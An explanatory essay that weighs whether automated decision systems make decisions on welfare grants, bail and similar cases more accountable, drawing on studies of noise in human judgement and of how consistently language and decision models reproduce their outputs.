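# The accountability and auditability case for replacing human judgement with trained decision systems

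## What is the argument, and what would it take for it to succeed?

The accountability and auditability case for automation is that institutions should hand many decisions about loans, bail, welfare benefits, insurance claims and job applications to trained decision systems, because those decisions would then be easier to check. Its supporters include scholars, officials and software companies. Trained decision systems are models fitted to data whose output settles a case, either outright or unless someone intervenes. Other cases for automation rest on speed, cost or accuracy, but this one rests on the fact that an auditor can run a model again on the same file, change one detail and see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with a caseworker. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues on these grounds that algorithms could make discrimination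 easier to prove.

As an example, a hypothetical office employs 40 officers to decide 10,000 hardship grant applications a year, or 250 each, roughly one per working day. An officer reads the file (a form, bank statements, a letter, sometimes a doctor's note), grants or refuses the application, and writes a few lines of reasons. A supervisor rereads a sample. Refused applicants can appeal to a tribunal. The head of the office is considering using a model to read each file and return the decision, and keeping a few staff for unusual cases.

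### The premises

Set out in steps, the case for the switch looks like this:

1. Human decisions vary. Two officers can reach opposite results on the same file, and so can one officer on different days. (Empirical.)
2. People cannot reliably report why they decided as they did. (Empirical.)
3. Staff and outsiders can re-run a model, log it, measure it and test it. (Empirical.)
4. A model does not resign or retire. (Empirical.)
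5. An organisation that can show its records is better protected when someone challenges it. (Empirical, though the answer depends on local law.)
6. So replacing the officers with a model makes the decisions more accountable. (The conclusion, which needs a normative step.)

Evidence can support or refute the first five, but each matters only as a comparison with the system the model would replace. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan reject the common reply that "humans are black boxes, too". They point out that employers, lenders and universities rarely leave a decision to one person's discretion. Because these institutions know that individuals are erratic, they surround decisions with rules, assigned roles and some chance to object. The model should therefore be compared with the whole office, including its rulebook, supervisor and tribunal,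 rather than with a single officer.

This seems to weaken the premise about self-report. Barocas and his co-authors quote the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who observes that institutions demand reasons from decision-makers because people are inscrutable and prone to error. Written reasons are meant to let the tribunal check the decision against the rules and the file, and they can do that even if they don't accurately describe the officer's thinking.

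The premise about protection has a different problem, because it is unclear who is protected. Good records help the office defend itself, and they may also help the applicant if she can get them. But a log that lets the office win appeals it should lose also counts as protection.

Even if all five premises hold, the argument still needs a value judgement that decisions which are easier to check are better to live under, and another that the office ought to switch. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan borrow a distinction from Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman between decisions that are arbitrary because they follow no consistent rule and decisions that are arbitrary because the rule has no good reason behind it. Their example of the second kind is a coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. A model that refused every applicant whose file had an odd number of pages would be perfectly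 repeatable, and an auditor could easily confirm that, but its decisions would still be arbitrary in the second sense.

In one real case, an automated system assessed sick people for a state-provided caregiver, using a form that asked about foot problems. For one amputee, the assessor entered "none". The entry was accurate, and the software could have processed it consistently while still missing the amputation. Letting an officer consider what the form leaves out makes decisions somewhat less consistent, and somebody has to decide how much consistency to give up for that freedom.

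The argument succeeds only if its factual premises hold when the trained system is compared with a competently run human office, and if the people proposing the switch can justify what would be lost.

### Weber's files and Porter's numbers

Most of these hopes are older than computers. Early in the twentieth century the German sociologist Max Weber described the modern office as having written files, general rules that officials can learn, and a hierarchy in which people can appeal from a lower office to a higher one. In *Economy and Society* (English translation, 1968), he wrote that a developed bureaucracy compares with other ways of organising work "exactly as does the machine" with production by hand. He stressed "calculable rules", which officials apply without regard for persons. He also described the extreme case, in which the judge is an automaton. People put documents and fees in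 at the top, and the verdict comes out at the bottom with the reasons. He noted that critics angrily rejected that picture, perhaps because thoroughly bureaucratic justice would come close to it.

The premise about staff who leave also has a counterpart in Weber. His example is Bismarck, who had made his ministers wholly dependent on him and was surprised to see them carry on undismayed after he resigned. On this account, a working bureaucracy continues when its officials leave. This sets a high bar for the argument, because Weber already credited offices full of people with continuity, consistency and records. He did not credit them with openness. He wrote that bureaucracies always tend to hide their knowledge and actions from criticism, and he called the "office secret" their own invention. Even complete records are therefore of little use to outsiders if the office won't let them see the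 files.

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued that officials and experts so often gave up judgement for numbers because of distrust. *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996) describes how leading American accountants argued in the 1920s and 1930s that figures alone mislead and that accountancy is an art of interpretation. They largely lost. Regulators wanted standard categories, and investors could sue an accountant who published a favourable opinion that proved wrong.

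His other main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law allowed a flood-control project only if the Corps found that benefits exceeded costs. Electricity companies and railways, which stood to lose business, sent representatives to Congress to attack the Corps's figures. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, measured benefits by different methods and got contradictory results. Their open fight lasted more than a decade, and uniform methods came to seem the only way to avoid another. Porter argues that the economists who took over the calculations gained influence because outsiders assumed they had no discretion to abuse.

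These cases explain why an institution under attack likes decisions it can defend by pointing to a procedure. They don't show that the decisions got better, and the accountants thought the public was worse off. The point also applies to the head of the grants office, because part of a model's appeal is that it lets the head say that no person made the decision.

Porter does see value in rules, though. In conversations with Florin, published as *The Greatest Number*, he used an example almost the same as the grants office. He said that when a few individuals award welfare benefits by their own sense of need, they may favour people close to them, and that this is especially bad for people whom others see as different. He argued that rigid rules enforce a kind of equality, and he also thought professional discretion could temper them.

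### Someone has to answer

The Corps spelled out its methods because it faced opposition. People with an interest in the outcome asked questions at hearings that the Corps could not ignore. Such questioning is central to the definition of accountability most widely used by scholars of algorithms, which comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct to the forum. The forum can question that account and judge it, and the actor may face consequences.

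Suppose the office refuses an application and the applicant appeals. The officer and the office are the actor, and the tribunal is the forum. The officer has to explain the refusal to the tribunal, which can ask why a missed rent payment counted against someone applying for hardship money. If the tribunal finds that it should not have, the office pays the grant, and the ruling may come up at the officer's next review.

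If a model replaces the officer, the log shows which file went in, which version of the model ran, and that it returned a 0.31 probability of a valid claim where the office requires 0.50. An auditor can run the file again and get 0.31, then delete the line about the missed payment and get 0.58. No cross-examination of an officer could match this, but it only provides information. The tribunal still needs somebody who must turn up, who can say why a missed payment should carry that much weight, and who has something to lose if the answer is bad. A model has no job, budget or reputation to lose. Bovens allows an organisation to be the actor, so the office can take on this role, but only if someone outside can oblige it to.

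Bovens says explicitly that transparency is not enough for accountability. It may give a forum the information it needs, but it does not guarantee that any particular forum will examine it. He also includes the possibility of consequences in his definition, because this separates being held to account from the "non-committal provision of information". The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity or an ombudsman's report that parliament later acts on. Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, apply the definition to machine learning and derive four things that any scheme has to specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. An office that publishes its model's error rate still leaves most of these unspecified.

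Auditability is the degree to which an outsider can use records and tests to check how an office made its decisions and how well. It is one part of accountability, but a decision-maker can have either with little of the other. For example, an officer who keeps no notes but has to face a tribunal with power over the result is accountable but barely auditable, while a model with flawless logs is auditable but barely accountable if no one has the authority to demand them.

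People often use the same word for two other ideas, explanation and liability. An explanation is the reason a person or a model gives for a single decision, and it may not match what caused the result. An auditor with 10,000 logged decisions might establish that the model refuses single parents more often than couples with the same income, and still be unable to tell one single parent why she was refused. Liability is the legal question of who must pay or put things right. A court can make the office compensate an applicant even if no log exists and nobody has explained the decision. If the law gives applicants no claim, the office may owe nothing, even with perfect logs.

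The premises draw on all of these. The premises about re-running and testing concern auditability, the one about poor self-report concerns explanation, and the one about protection by records mostly concerns liability. An argument that succeeds on one may still fail on the others, which is easy to miss because the conclusion uses the word "accountable".

### Three kinds of trained system

What an auditor can get out of a log also depends on the kind of model the office buys.

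A scoring model is trained on a table in which each row is a past application. The columns hold facts such as income, rent and household size, and one further column holds the outcome to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues separate two programs that people often confuse. The "trainer" searches the past data for the rule that best meets a stated objective. The "screener" is the resulting rule, which gives each new applicant a score. What the screener predicts depends on the outcome column. If that column holds the 40 officers' past decisions, the screener will imitate the officers, including their bad habits. If it records whether applicants fell into rent arrears within six months, the screener will predict arrears and may depart from the office's past practice. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan count these as different forms of automation, and distinguish both from software that applies rules people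 have written down, which involves no training.

A language model reads text and writes text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The office could give it the whole file, including the letter and the doctor's note, and ask for a decision with reasons. It would not need a table of past cases. The answer is prose, so other software has to parse and check it before the office can act on it. The answer may also contain an invented fact or no decision at all.

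Decision models are the newest kind of trained decision system. In September 2026 a start-up called TypeSafe AI released Jev, which takes in text as a language model does but returns only values whose form the user has fixed in advance. It gives a probability with each value but no reasons. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, describes the three types of question Jev answers. For a yes/no question, the user poses a statement ("this applicant meets the hardship test") and gets a number between 0 and 1. For a choice question, Jev spreads probability over a list of options, such as the possible grounds for refusal. For a score question, it returns a point on a scale the user has described, such as urgency from 1 to 5.

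Rivals to Jev appeared within weeks. *Decision models like Jev handle what SQL rules cannot* (Kerner, 2026) lists new options from AWS, OpenAI and Cloudflare, and *Microsoft Takes Aim at Jev With a Fast, Cheap Decision Model* (Smith, 2026) reports one from Microsoft. In the modest uses Kerner describes, the model decides whether a support ticket is urgent or whether two donor records belong to the same person. Deciding who gets a hardship grant is a much more serious use, and Willison hopes nobody will use Jev even to rank job applicants, because the number it produces could hide all kinds of bias.

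TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), makes larger claims in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. He writes that Jev "can't" hallucinate, which is true in the narrow sense that its output always has a permitted form. Jev can still wrongly refuse an application in the correct format. He also describes the probabilities as calibrated. If they are, about 80 of every 100 applications that score 0.80 meet the test.

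The price matters more to the audit argument than either claim. Jev costs $0.042 per million tokens of input, and output is free. If each file is 5,000 tokens long, the office's 10,000 applications come to 50 million tokens, or $2.10 for the year. The office could run its entire caseload a hundred times, changing a different detail each time, for $210. Few institutions could afford to test their staff on that scale, even if the staff agreed.

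Turning a probability into a decision requires weighing the harms of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that an applicant meets the test, *a* the harm of paying someone who does not, and *b* the harm of refusing someone who does. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*a* for granting and *pb* for refusing, so granting is less harmful whenever *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.50 and the applicant at 0.31 is refused. If a wrongful refusal is three times as bad, the cut-off falls to 0.25 and the same applicant gets the grant, with no change to the file or the model. No amount of training data contains that ratio, so the head of the office or the legislature has to choose it, and the tribunal can ask them to defend their choice.

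## How consistent are human decision-makers?

The argument for replacing human judgement starts from the premise that human decisions vary. Some variation is proper, since applicants with different needs should get different answers. The problem is variation between decisions that ought to match, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call noise. They distinguish it from bias, which is error in one direction. Their *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error* illustrates the difference with teams shooting at a target. A biased team puts its shots close together but off to one side, while a noisy team scatters them around the bull's-eye.

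### How bias and noise add up

Kahneman gave the formula in an interview with Nesterak, *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the hardship office's 40 officers also set the size of each grant, and that every file has a right amount. The error in a decision is the amount awarded minus the right amount. Bias is the average error, and noise is the standard deviation of the errors, which measures how widely they spread around that average. The average squared error equals the bias squared plus the noise squared. Each error is the bias plus a deviation from it, so its square is the bias squared, plus the deviation squared, plus twice the product of the two. The deviations average to zero over all decisions, so the product does too, which leaves the bias squared and the average squared deviation, which is the noise squared.

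*Precision in the Face of Noise*, a paper for doctors who plan radiotherapy, divides noise into two parts with the formula system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Level noise arises because some officers are stingier than others across all cases. Pattern noise arises because officers weigh particular cases differently. For example, one may give more weight to debt and another to illness. Pattern noise also includes occasion noise, which is day-to-day variation within one officer and can come from tiredness or time pressure. According to slides from the National Academies, pattern noise is the largest component.

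Suppose the office pays $200 too little on average. Differences in severity have a standard deviation of $300, and differences in weighing cases have a standard deviation of $400. Their squares add, so total noise is √(300² + 400²) = $500. By the same rule, if day-to-day variation accounts for $240 of the $400, the stable part is √(400² − 240²) = $320. The mean squared error is 200² + 500² = 290,000. Removing all the noise while keeping the same average would reduce this error to 40,000, a cut of 86%.

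A perfectly repeatable model can still be less accurate than the 40 officers who disagree with one another. If it underpaid everyone by $540, its squared error would be 540² = 291,600, slightly higher than theirs. The officers' inconsistency is therefore not enough reason to buy a model.

The condition about keeping the same average also matters. Suppose half the officers award $300 less than the office average and half award $300 more. The office could end those differences by letting one officer decide everything. If it picks a strict officer, the average underpayment becomes $500, and the error rises to 500² + 400² = 410,000. If it picks a generous one, the office overpays by $100 on average and the error falls to 170,000. The mean of those two results is 290,000, the same as the office's original error. Picking the officer at random therefore makes awards more uniform but, on average,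 no more accurate. A model also imposes a single standard, so any gain in accuracy depends on how good that standard is.

An organisation can measure its noise by running what Kahneman calls a noise audit. People who do the same job each judge the same realistic case, and the organisation compares their answers. Nobody has to know the right answer, so noise is much easier to measure than bias. For the same reason, the audit can't show whether a new model underpays by $100 or by $540. The formula also treats an overpayment and an underpayment of the same size as equally bad, which the organisation may not accept.

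### Bail hearings in Harris County

Some of the most detailed recent evidence on human consistency comes from Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 cases there from 2020 to 2025 and modelled 21 magistrates. Under a 2019 court settlement, the county promptly releases most people charged with misdemeanours without asking for money, but some, such as those charged with domestic violence or repeat drink-driving, still go before a magistrate. After hearing from the prosecutor and a public defender, the magistrate either grants a personal bond, which requires no money up front, or sets a secured bond, which does. Only 17.5% of the cases studied ended in a personal bond.

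The researchers tested whether simple decision trees could reproduce each magistrate's decisions. These trees are short series of yes/no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 or has more than one earlier warrant. For each magistrate, a computer listed every small tree that predicted the decisions about as well as the best one. If all of those trees got a case wrong, the researchers classed it as unexplained. Unexplained cases made up 2% to 33% of the total, depending on the magistrate, and about 18% overall.

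They then set the unexplained cases aside and fitted one tree per magistrate to the rest, with at most five levels of questions. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of decisions. This result overstates the trees' accuracy, because the researchers had already removed the cases that trees could not predict. With those cases included, the best small tree reached 85% for only four magistrates, although the researchers also penalised those trees more heavily for complexity.

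The 21 magistrates followed different rules. Age mattered for all of them, and the number of earlier warrants mattered for 19. An indicator for African American defendants ranked among the 15 most important variables for 12 magistrates, though that alone doesn't prove discrimination. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the models of two magistrates gave opposite answers in 94% of cases.

Manchanda and colleagues compared magistrates' actual decisions by matching a case with two similar ones, one from the same magistrate and one from a different magistrate, and checking whether the results agreed. They did this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. Similar cases had the same result 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did.

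50% is a poor baseline for the 55% agreement rate, which the paper calls close to random guessing, because one outcome is much more common than the other. Two magistrates who ignored the files and each granted 17.5% of bonds at random would agree 71% of the time (0.175² + 0.825²), so even 76% isn't impressive. Agreement across magistrates could fall below 71% if some grant bonds far more often than others, or if granted bonds were unusually common among the matched cases. The magistrates also saw somewhat different mixes of defendants. The gap between 76% and 55% is still good evidence that it matters which magistrate a defendant gets, but neither figure measures noise alone.

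The researchers went through the records of 100 of the unexplained cases by hand and found an explanation for every one, which makes it harder to attribute the inconsistency to caprice. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with the boxes for both kinds of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew something that was missing from the county's data. One defendant, for example, said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere. The rest depended on details that the magistrate heard in court or read in the file. Two family assault cases looked alike in the data, but the magistrate granted a personal bond in only one because the violence differed in severity.

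Manchanda and colleagues call all of this noise, because it gets in the way of modelling the magistrates. Most of it is not noise in Kahneman's sense, which covers only unwanted variation. Few people would want a magistrate to ignore that a defendant was locked up on the day he missed court. An auditor with only the county's database would see matching files with opposite results and might count that as a fault. A model trained on the same database would not capture the difference, much as the caregiving form did not capture the amputation.

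This doesn't completely clear the magistrates. The researchers don't say how many of the 100 cases were clerical errors and how many involved relevant facts, and a magistrate's written reason may not be what drove the decision. But the researchers hand-checked only cases that the trees failed to predict, so unrecorded details could also explain some of the disagreement among the cases they kept.

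The researchers say they do not advocate replacing judges with algorithms. They want people available for unusual cases and for cases where the data about a defendant are wrong, which they say is common in criminal justice records. The agreement figures also leave out a safeguard in Harris County, where an elected judge may review a magistrate's ruling on the next business day.

### Insurers, asylum judges and mammogram readers

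The best-known noise audit took place at an insurance company. Underwriters, who set premiums, each priced the same policies, and claims adjusters each valued the same claims. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the median difference was 55% among underwriters and 43% among adjusters. If the 55% is measured against the average of two quotes, one underwriter might ask for $1,000 and another for about $1,760. When Kahneman and his co-authors asked 828 senior executives from various industries how much variation they expected among experts, the median answer was 10%.

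These numbers come from one company, and most accounts of them are second-hand. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Noisy Business of the Law and Insurance Claims* (2019), a law firm's blog post, puts the number of underwriters at about 50 and reports a difference of nearly 60% at another insurer. A more recent audit, reported in *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis*, had only seven participants, experts on the disease risks of releasing the sihek, a kingfisher from Guam. Their best guesses differed by an average of 94% to 151%, depending on the disease. A second round of estimates did little to reduce the noise, which rose for nine of the 20 quantities, fell for seven and stayed the same for four. But these experts were estimating rare events, so their disagreement is a poor guide to how much a grants office should expect.

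Asylum decisions offer much larger samples. If a US immigration court assigns cases at random, as the government claims, its judges should receive similar mixes of cases. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), from the nonprofit data research project TRAC, gives each judge's grant rate over six years. The rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York. These are the extremes in each court, so a typical pair of judges would differ less.

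Part of the range may also come from factors other than the judges' temperaments. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) lists detention, nationality, legal representation and current policy among the influences. Of the 130 judges who decided cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters became more likely to deny asylum, and the median increase was 28 percentage points. A judge who joined late would therefore look harsher than one who left early, even if both would have decided the same case the same way.

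Judges can become much more consistent by denying nearly every case, without reading the files any more carefully. Immigration judges denied 94% of asylum cases in June 2026, whereas a few years earlier they had granted more than half. Two judges who each granted half their cases at random would agree 50% of the time, but if each denied 94% at random, they would agree 89% of the time.

Judges who approve the same share of claimants can also disagree about which ones to approve. In *Judicial Errors*, Norris (2017) studied Canadian refugee appeals, which pass through two rounds, and used the second judge's decision to check the first. This let him separate how severe a judge was from which claimants the judge thought deserved to win. Judges with equal approval rates still disagreed about 13% of claimants, roughly halfway between perfect consistency and deciding at random.

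Doctors who read scans appear more consistent, at least at first. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) used records from 401,682 women screened by the English breast screening programme between 2012 and 2014. Two readers looked at each woman's mammograms and decided, without knowing the other's decision, whether to recall her for more tests. They agreed for 93.6% of women at a first screening and 97.2% at later ones.

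Readers agreed on nearly all the women they saw, but most of that agreement concerns women whom both readers passed as clear. Of the 10,721 women whom at least one reader wanted to recall at first screenings, both wanted to recall 5,179, or 48%. At later screenings, the share was 46%.

Two readers also count as agreeing when they both miss a cancer. Doctors found cancer in 1,279 women at a first screening, at the next one, or between the two. Both readers had cleared 461 of these women at the first screening. Some of those tumours may not yet have been visible to any reader, but all 461 women count as cases of perfect agreement.

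Two readers in the screening programme assess each scan, and arbitration resolves any disagreement. At first screenings, the first reader recalled 9.6% of women and the second 8.9%, while the final recall rate was 7.5%. The programme therefore uses disagreement to identify scans that need another look. Figures on how often two readers disagree don't account for arbitration.

### The hungry judges

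Many writers on erratic human decisions cite *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which analysed 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests for early release. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none by the end. After a food break, the rate returned to about 65%. The researchers concluded that repeated decisions tired the judges, who then fell back on the easier choice of refusing.

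This would show dramatic occasion noise only if the order of cases was effectively random. *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (Chatziathanasiou, 2022) reviews the evidence that it wasn't. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard interviewed court staff and found that the panel tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and usually took prisoners without lawyers last. These prisoners were less likely to succeed at any hour. The original team replied that the effect remained after they accounted for legal representation, but they did not report how large it then was.

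Even a judge who never got tired or hungry could produce a similar pattern. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated such a judge, who worked through randomly ordered cases and stopped when the next would run past the time limit. Favourable rulings take longer to write, so fewer fit into the last minutes before a break, and their share fell towards the end of each simulated session.

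Newer studies have found much smaller effects or none. Shroff and Vamvourellis (2022), in *Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue*, studied 96,318 hearings before 41 judges in a large American city. After they adjusted for differences between cases, release rates fell by about six percentage points in the hours before lunch and before dinner. Release rates stayed flat after the meal for the rest of each shift, whereas the hunger theory predicts that they would recover.

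In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether fatigue changed how nurses on a Swedish medical advice line rated the urgency of callers' needs. If it did, tired nurses should have fallen back on their usual rating or chosen a more urgent one. In every main test, the data were more than 22 times as likely under no effect as under the predicted effect. The researchers had fixed their predictions and methods before running these tests, which left them less room to find a pattern by chance.

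Tiredness is only one possible source of occasion noise, so these results don't show that people would decide the same case the same way twice. They do remove the most vivid example, the hungry judges, from the argument for automation. Chatziathanasiou objects that writers on AI in law use that example to make courts look so arbitrary that almost any software would seem an improvement. The evidence that different people decide similar cases differently is much stronger. An office that wants to act on it can start by having all 40 of its officers decide the same 20 files.

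## Does a trained system give the same decision every time?

If the office ran those 20 files through a model twice, the two sets of decisions would usually match, but with many current models it could not count on that. Whether the model is more consistent than the officers also depends on what "repeatable" means, because the word covers at least four tests:

- In a rerun test, the office submits exactly the same file again.
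- In a rewording test, it submits the same facts in other words or in another order, for example with the doctor's note before the bank statements.
- In a similar-case test, it submits the files of two applicants whose circumstances are nearly the same.
- In an update test, it submits an old file a year later, after the provider has replaced the model or the office has retrained it.

A fixed scoring formula gives the same decision every time it is run on the same entries. Suppose the office awards 3 points if rent takes more than half of a household's income, 2 if a child lives there and 1 for a recent illness, and pays a grant at 4 points or more. Anyone can add up the points by hand. The wording of the applicant's letter can't change the total, and the same entries will give the same result next year unless someone amends the formula.

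The similar-case test is harder to pass. A family with a child gets 5 points if rent takes 51% of its income and 2 points if rent takes 49%, so two nearly identical families get opposite results. Two clerks may also disagree about whether an illness three months ago counts as recent, which would move some of the officers' inconsistency to the person filling in the form. A model that reads the whole file removes the need for the form, but it may give different decisions on the same file.

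### Why identical files can get different answers

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token. Suppose that, after reading an application, it gives 0.6 to "grant" and 0.4 to "refuse". Many services then draw a token at random according to those probabilities. The model would grant the application in six runs out of ten, on average, and any two runs would disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so it should grant this application every time.

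Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee the same output, because the probabilities can change between runs. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round as they go, so the order of a calculation can affect its result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it returns 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it returns 0.1. A language model performs an enormous number of additions for every token.

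The order of the additions changes mostly because of other people's requests. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and the graphics chip (GPU) may split up the additions differently for different batch sizes. Willison (2025) quotes researchers at Thinking Machines, who concluded that this changing load is the main reason nearly all hosted language models give varying answers. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, add that a server may cut a long prompt into different chunks, or reuse stored results from an earlier request that began the same way. An applicant's result could therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

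For most applicants, the variation between runs is too small to matter. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran four models on four types of chip and measured how much each token's probability changed between runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 changed much more than those near 0 or 1. An applicant at 0.499 could therefore cross a cut-off of 0.50 on the next run, while one at 0.99 would stay above it. When a model also writes out its reasons, one changed token can alter everything after it, so a long answer has more chances to diverge than a yes or no.

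A provider may also change the model version, hardware or serving software behind a hosted system without changing the name that customers use. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, found a possible case with Gemini 3.8 Flash. On each of two consecutive days, the model gave the same verdict in all five runs of each prompt, but its verdict on one or two prompts differed between the days. The model's name stayed the same, and a customer has no way to find out what, if anything, had changed behind it.

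### What exact repetition takes

Engineers can remove the batch effect by making the chip do its additions in the same order however busy the server is. Qin and colleagues define the goal as scores that match to the last bit whenever the model, set-up, prompt and starting point for any random draws are the same, whatever else the server is doing.

Existing products don't always meet that standard. Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of two serving programs, vLLM and SGLang. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's results matched in every comparison, but SGLang's did so in only one of its two configurations. With another, Gemma 3 4B, both programs produced mismatches in every kind of test. Their own system, Vosti, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. A difference in the last bit rarely changes a decision, so these mismatches matter less to a grants office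 than they might seem to. But a buyer can't assume that a setting labelled "deterministic" works for every model.

Estimates of how much deterministic output slows a server vary widely. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request out of 11 needed a deterministic answer, the server's total output fell by 56%, because the whole batch had to use slower software. *CoRun* (2026) reports that controlling the size and shape of each batch produces 15% to 324% more output than the standard deterministic approach. The hardship office's whole caseload would cost about $2 a year at Jev's prices, so even doubling that would be trivial. The harder problem is that the office can't change these settings on someone else's server, so it may have to run a model itself.

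Suzuki ran Gemma 4 31B, a model that anyone can download, with a deterministic setting. The system read public documents about blood glucose meters and judged whether they met requirements taken from US Food and Drug Administration guidance. Across 776 assessments, every output stayed identical after restarts, interruptions and changes of order, and on a second machine with the same type of GPU. In a separate comparison, the deterministic setting made the job take 18% longer. Moving to a different type of GPU changed 34 of the 776 verdicts (4.4%), even with the same model and software. An office that wants to reproduce a decision years later would therefore need to keep the old hardware as well as the old model.

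In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA called an algorithm "locked" if it gives the same result for the same input. The points formula is locked, and so is Suzuki's system as long as its hardware and settings stay the same.

### How often reruns change the decision

The largest test of decision models so far is a November 2026 audit, *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026), which put questions about social stereotypes to 12 models and collected 1,638,000 decisions. The audit reran ten set-ups with the questions shuffled, which changed the batches, and 0.52% of 1.19 million matched choices changed. Rerunning them with a different batch size also changed 0.52%. If the same rate held for hardship grants, 52 of the office's 10,000 decisions would change on a rerun.

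The average combines very different results from individual models. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model with no special training for decisions, changed up to 4.2% of its choices, while some others changed none. Among the models that report a confidence level, none of the 454,372 choices with a confidence of at least 0.7 changed. However, all ten set-ups ran on the researchers' own hardware, and the audit did not rerun Jev, which is available only as a hosted service.

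Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested hosted services in *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*. They gave 13 decision models the same 1,273 medical exam questions three times. The models chose the same answer all three times on 92.3% to 100% of the questions, and four models reached 100%. Jev was consistent on 98.1% of the questions and gave differing answers to the other 24. Its number of correct answers varied by no more than four between runs, so an auditor who compared only the accuracy figures would have missed most of the changes.

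Jev's probabilities were less stable than its answers. The probability of the chosen answer stayed the same across all three runs for only 45% of questions, though the average shift between two runs was small, about 0.015. Freyer and colleagues give the example of a clinic that automatically accepts answers at 0.90 or above and sends the rest to a person. An answer at 0.89 in one run and 0.91 in another would get human review only in the first run. In the hardship office, such a shift could determine whether anyone reads an applicant's file.

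Grading tasks give similar results. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested models on marking work against written criteria. In five passes over a set of chemistry answers, about 3% of Jev's verdicts changed at least once. Perplexity's Decider, another decision model, gave identical results in two runs a few minutes apart. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, gave the same verdict in both of its runs on only 71 of 82 items.

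Language models that also have to cite evidence vary more. Suzuki sent 70 prompts about the glucose meters to 14 commercial deployments, each a single model reached through one company's service, five times on each of two days. All 14 gave varying responses to at least one prompt, and 12 changed at least one verdict. Within one day, the number of prompts with a changed verdict ranged from 0 to 18 of the 70.

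One prompt was about whether a study had used at least two meters, with at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 returned "Satisfied" and cited experiments that used ten meters. In another, it returned "Not satisfied" and cited different experiments from the same document. In the other three runs that day, it returned "Cannot determine". Across all 70 prompts, its verdict changed on 11 and the passages it cited changed on 23. An applicant who appeals needs to know which facts counted against her, so the tribunal would still have a problem if the verdict stayed the same but the cited evidence changed.

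Much of this variation probably comes from sampling. Eight of the 14 deployments rejected a temperature of zero, and four more accepted the setting but ignored it. The results therefore apply to what a customer can buy today and don't show that language models have to vary this much.

Khatchadourian and Franco (2025) conclude in *LLM Output Drift* that small models suit regulated work better. They tested five models on financial tasks, with 16 runs in each condition. At temperature zero, two small models produced identical text every time, while GPT-OSS-120B, the largest, did so in only 12.5% of runs. Sixteen runs are few, and Suzuki's results suggest another explanation, that the way a company serves a model can matter at least as much as its size. When eight senders submitted prompts at once, Gemma 4 31B gave identical output on all 70 prompts with the deterministic setting on, but its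 output varied on 58 of them with the setting off.

Comparing text character by character is also stricter than most offices need. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose counting only the differences that affect later steps. Consistency also depends on the task. In Khatchadourian and Franco's tests with a little randomness switched on, database queries still came out the same, but answers to questions about company filings matched in only 25% to 75% of runs.

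### The same facts in a different order

Rewording a question changes the decision far more often than rerunning it does. Mozo Quesada and colleagues asked each three-option question a second time with the first two options swapped. The share of choices that changed ranged from 0.0% to 72.6%, depending on the model and the subject of the question. Von, which was designed to ignore the order of options, never changed its choice. Jev changed 0.1% to 2.1% of its choices, Clef 5.4% to 9.5%, and Laya 22.2% to 32.9%. The highest share came from the small untuned model that also varied most on reruns.

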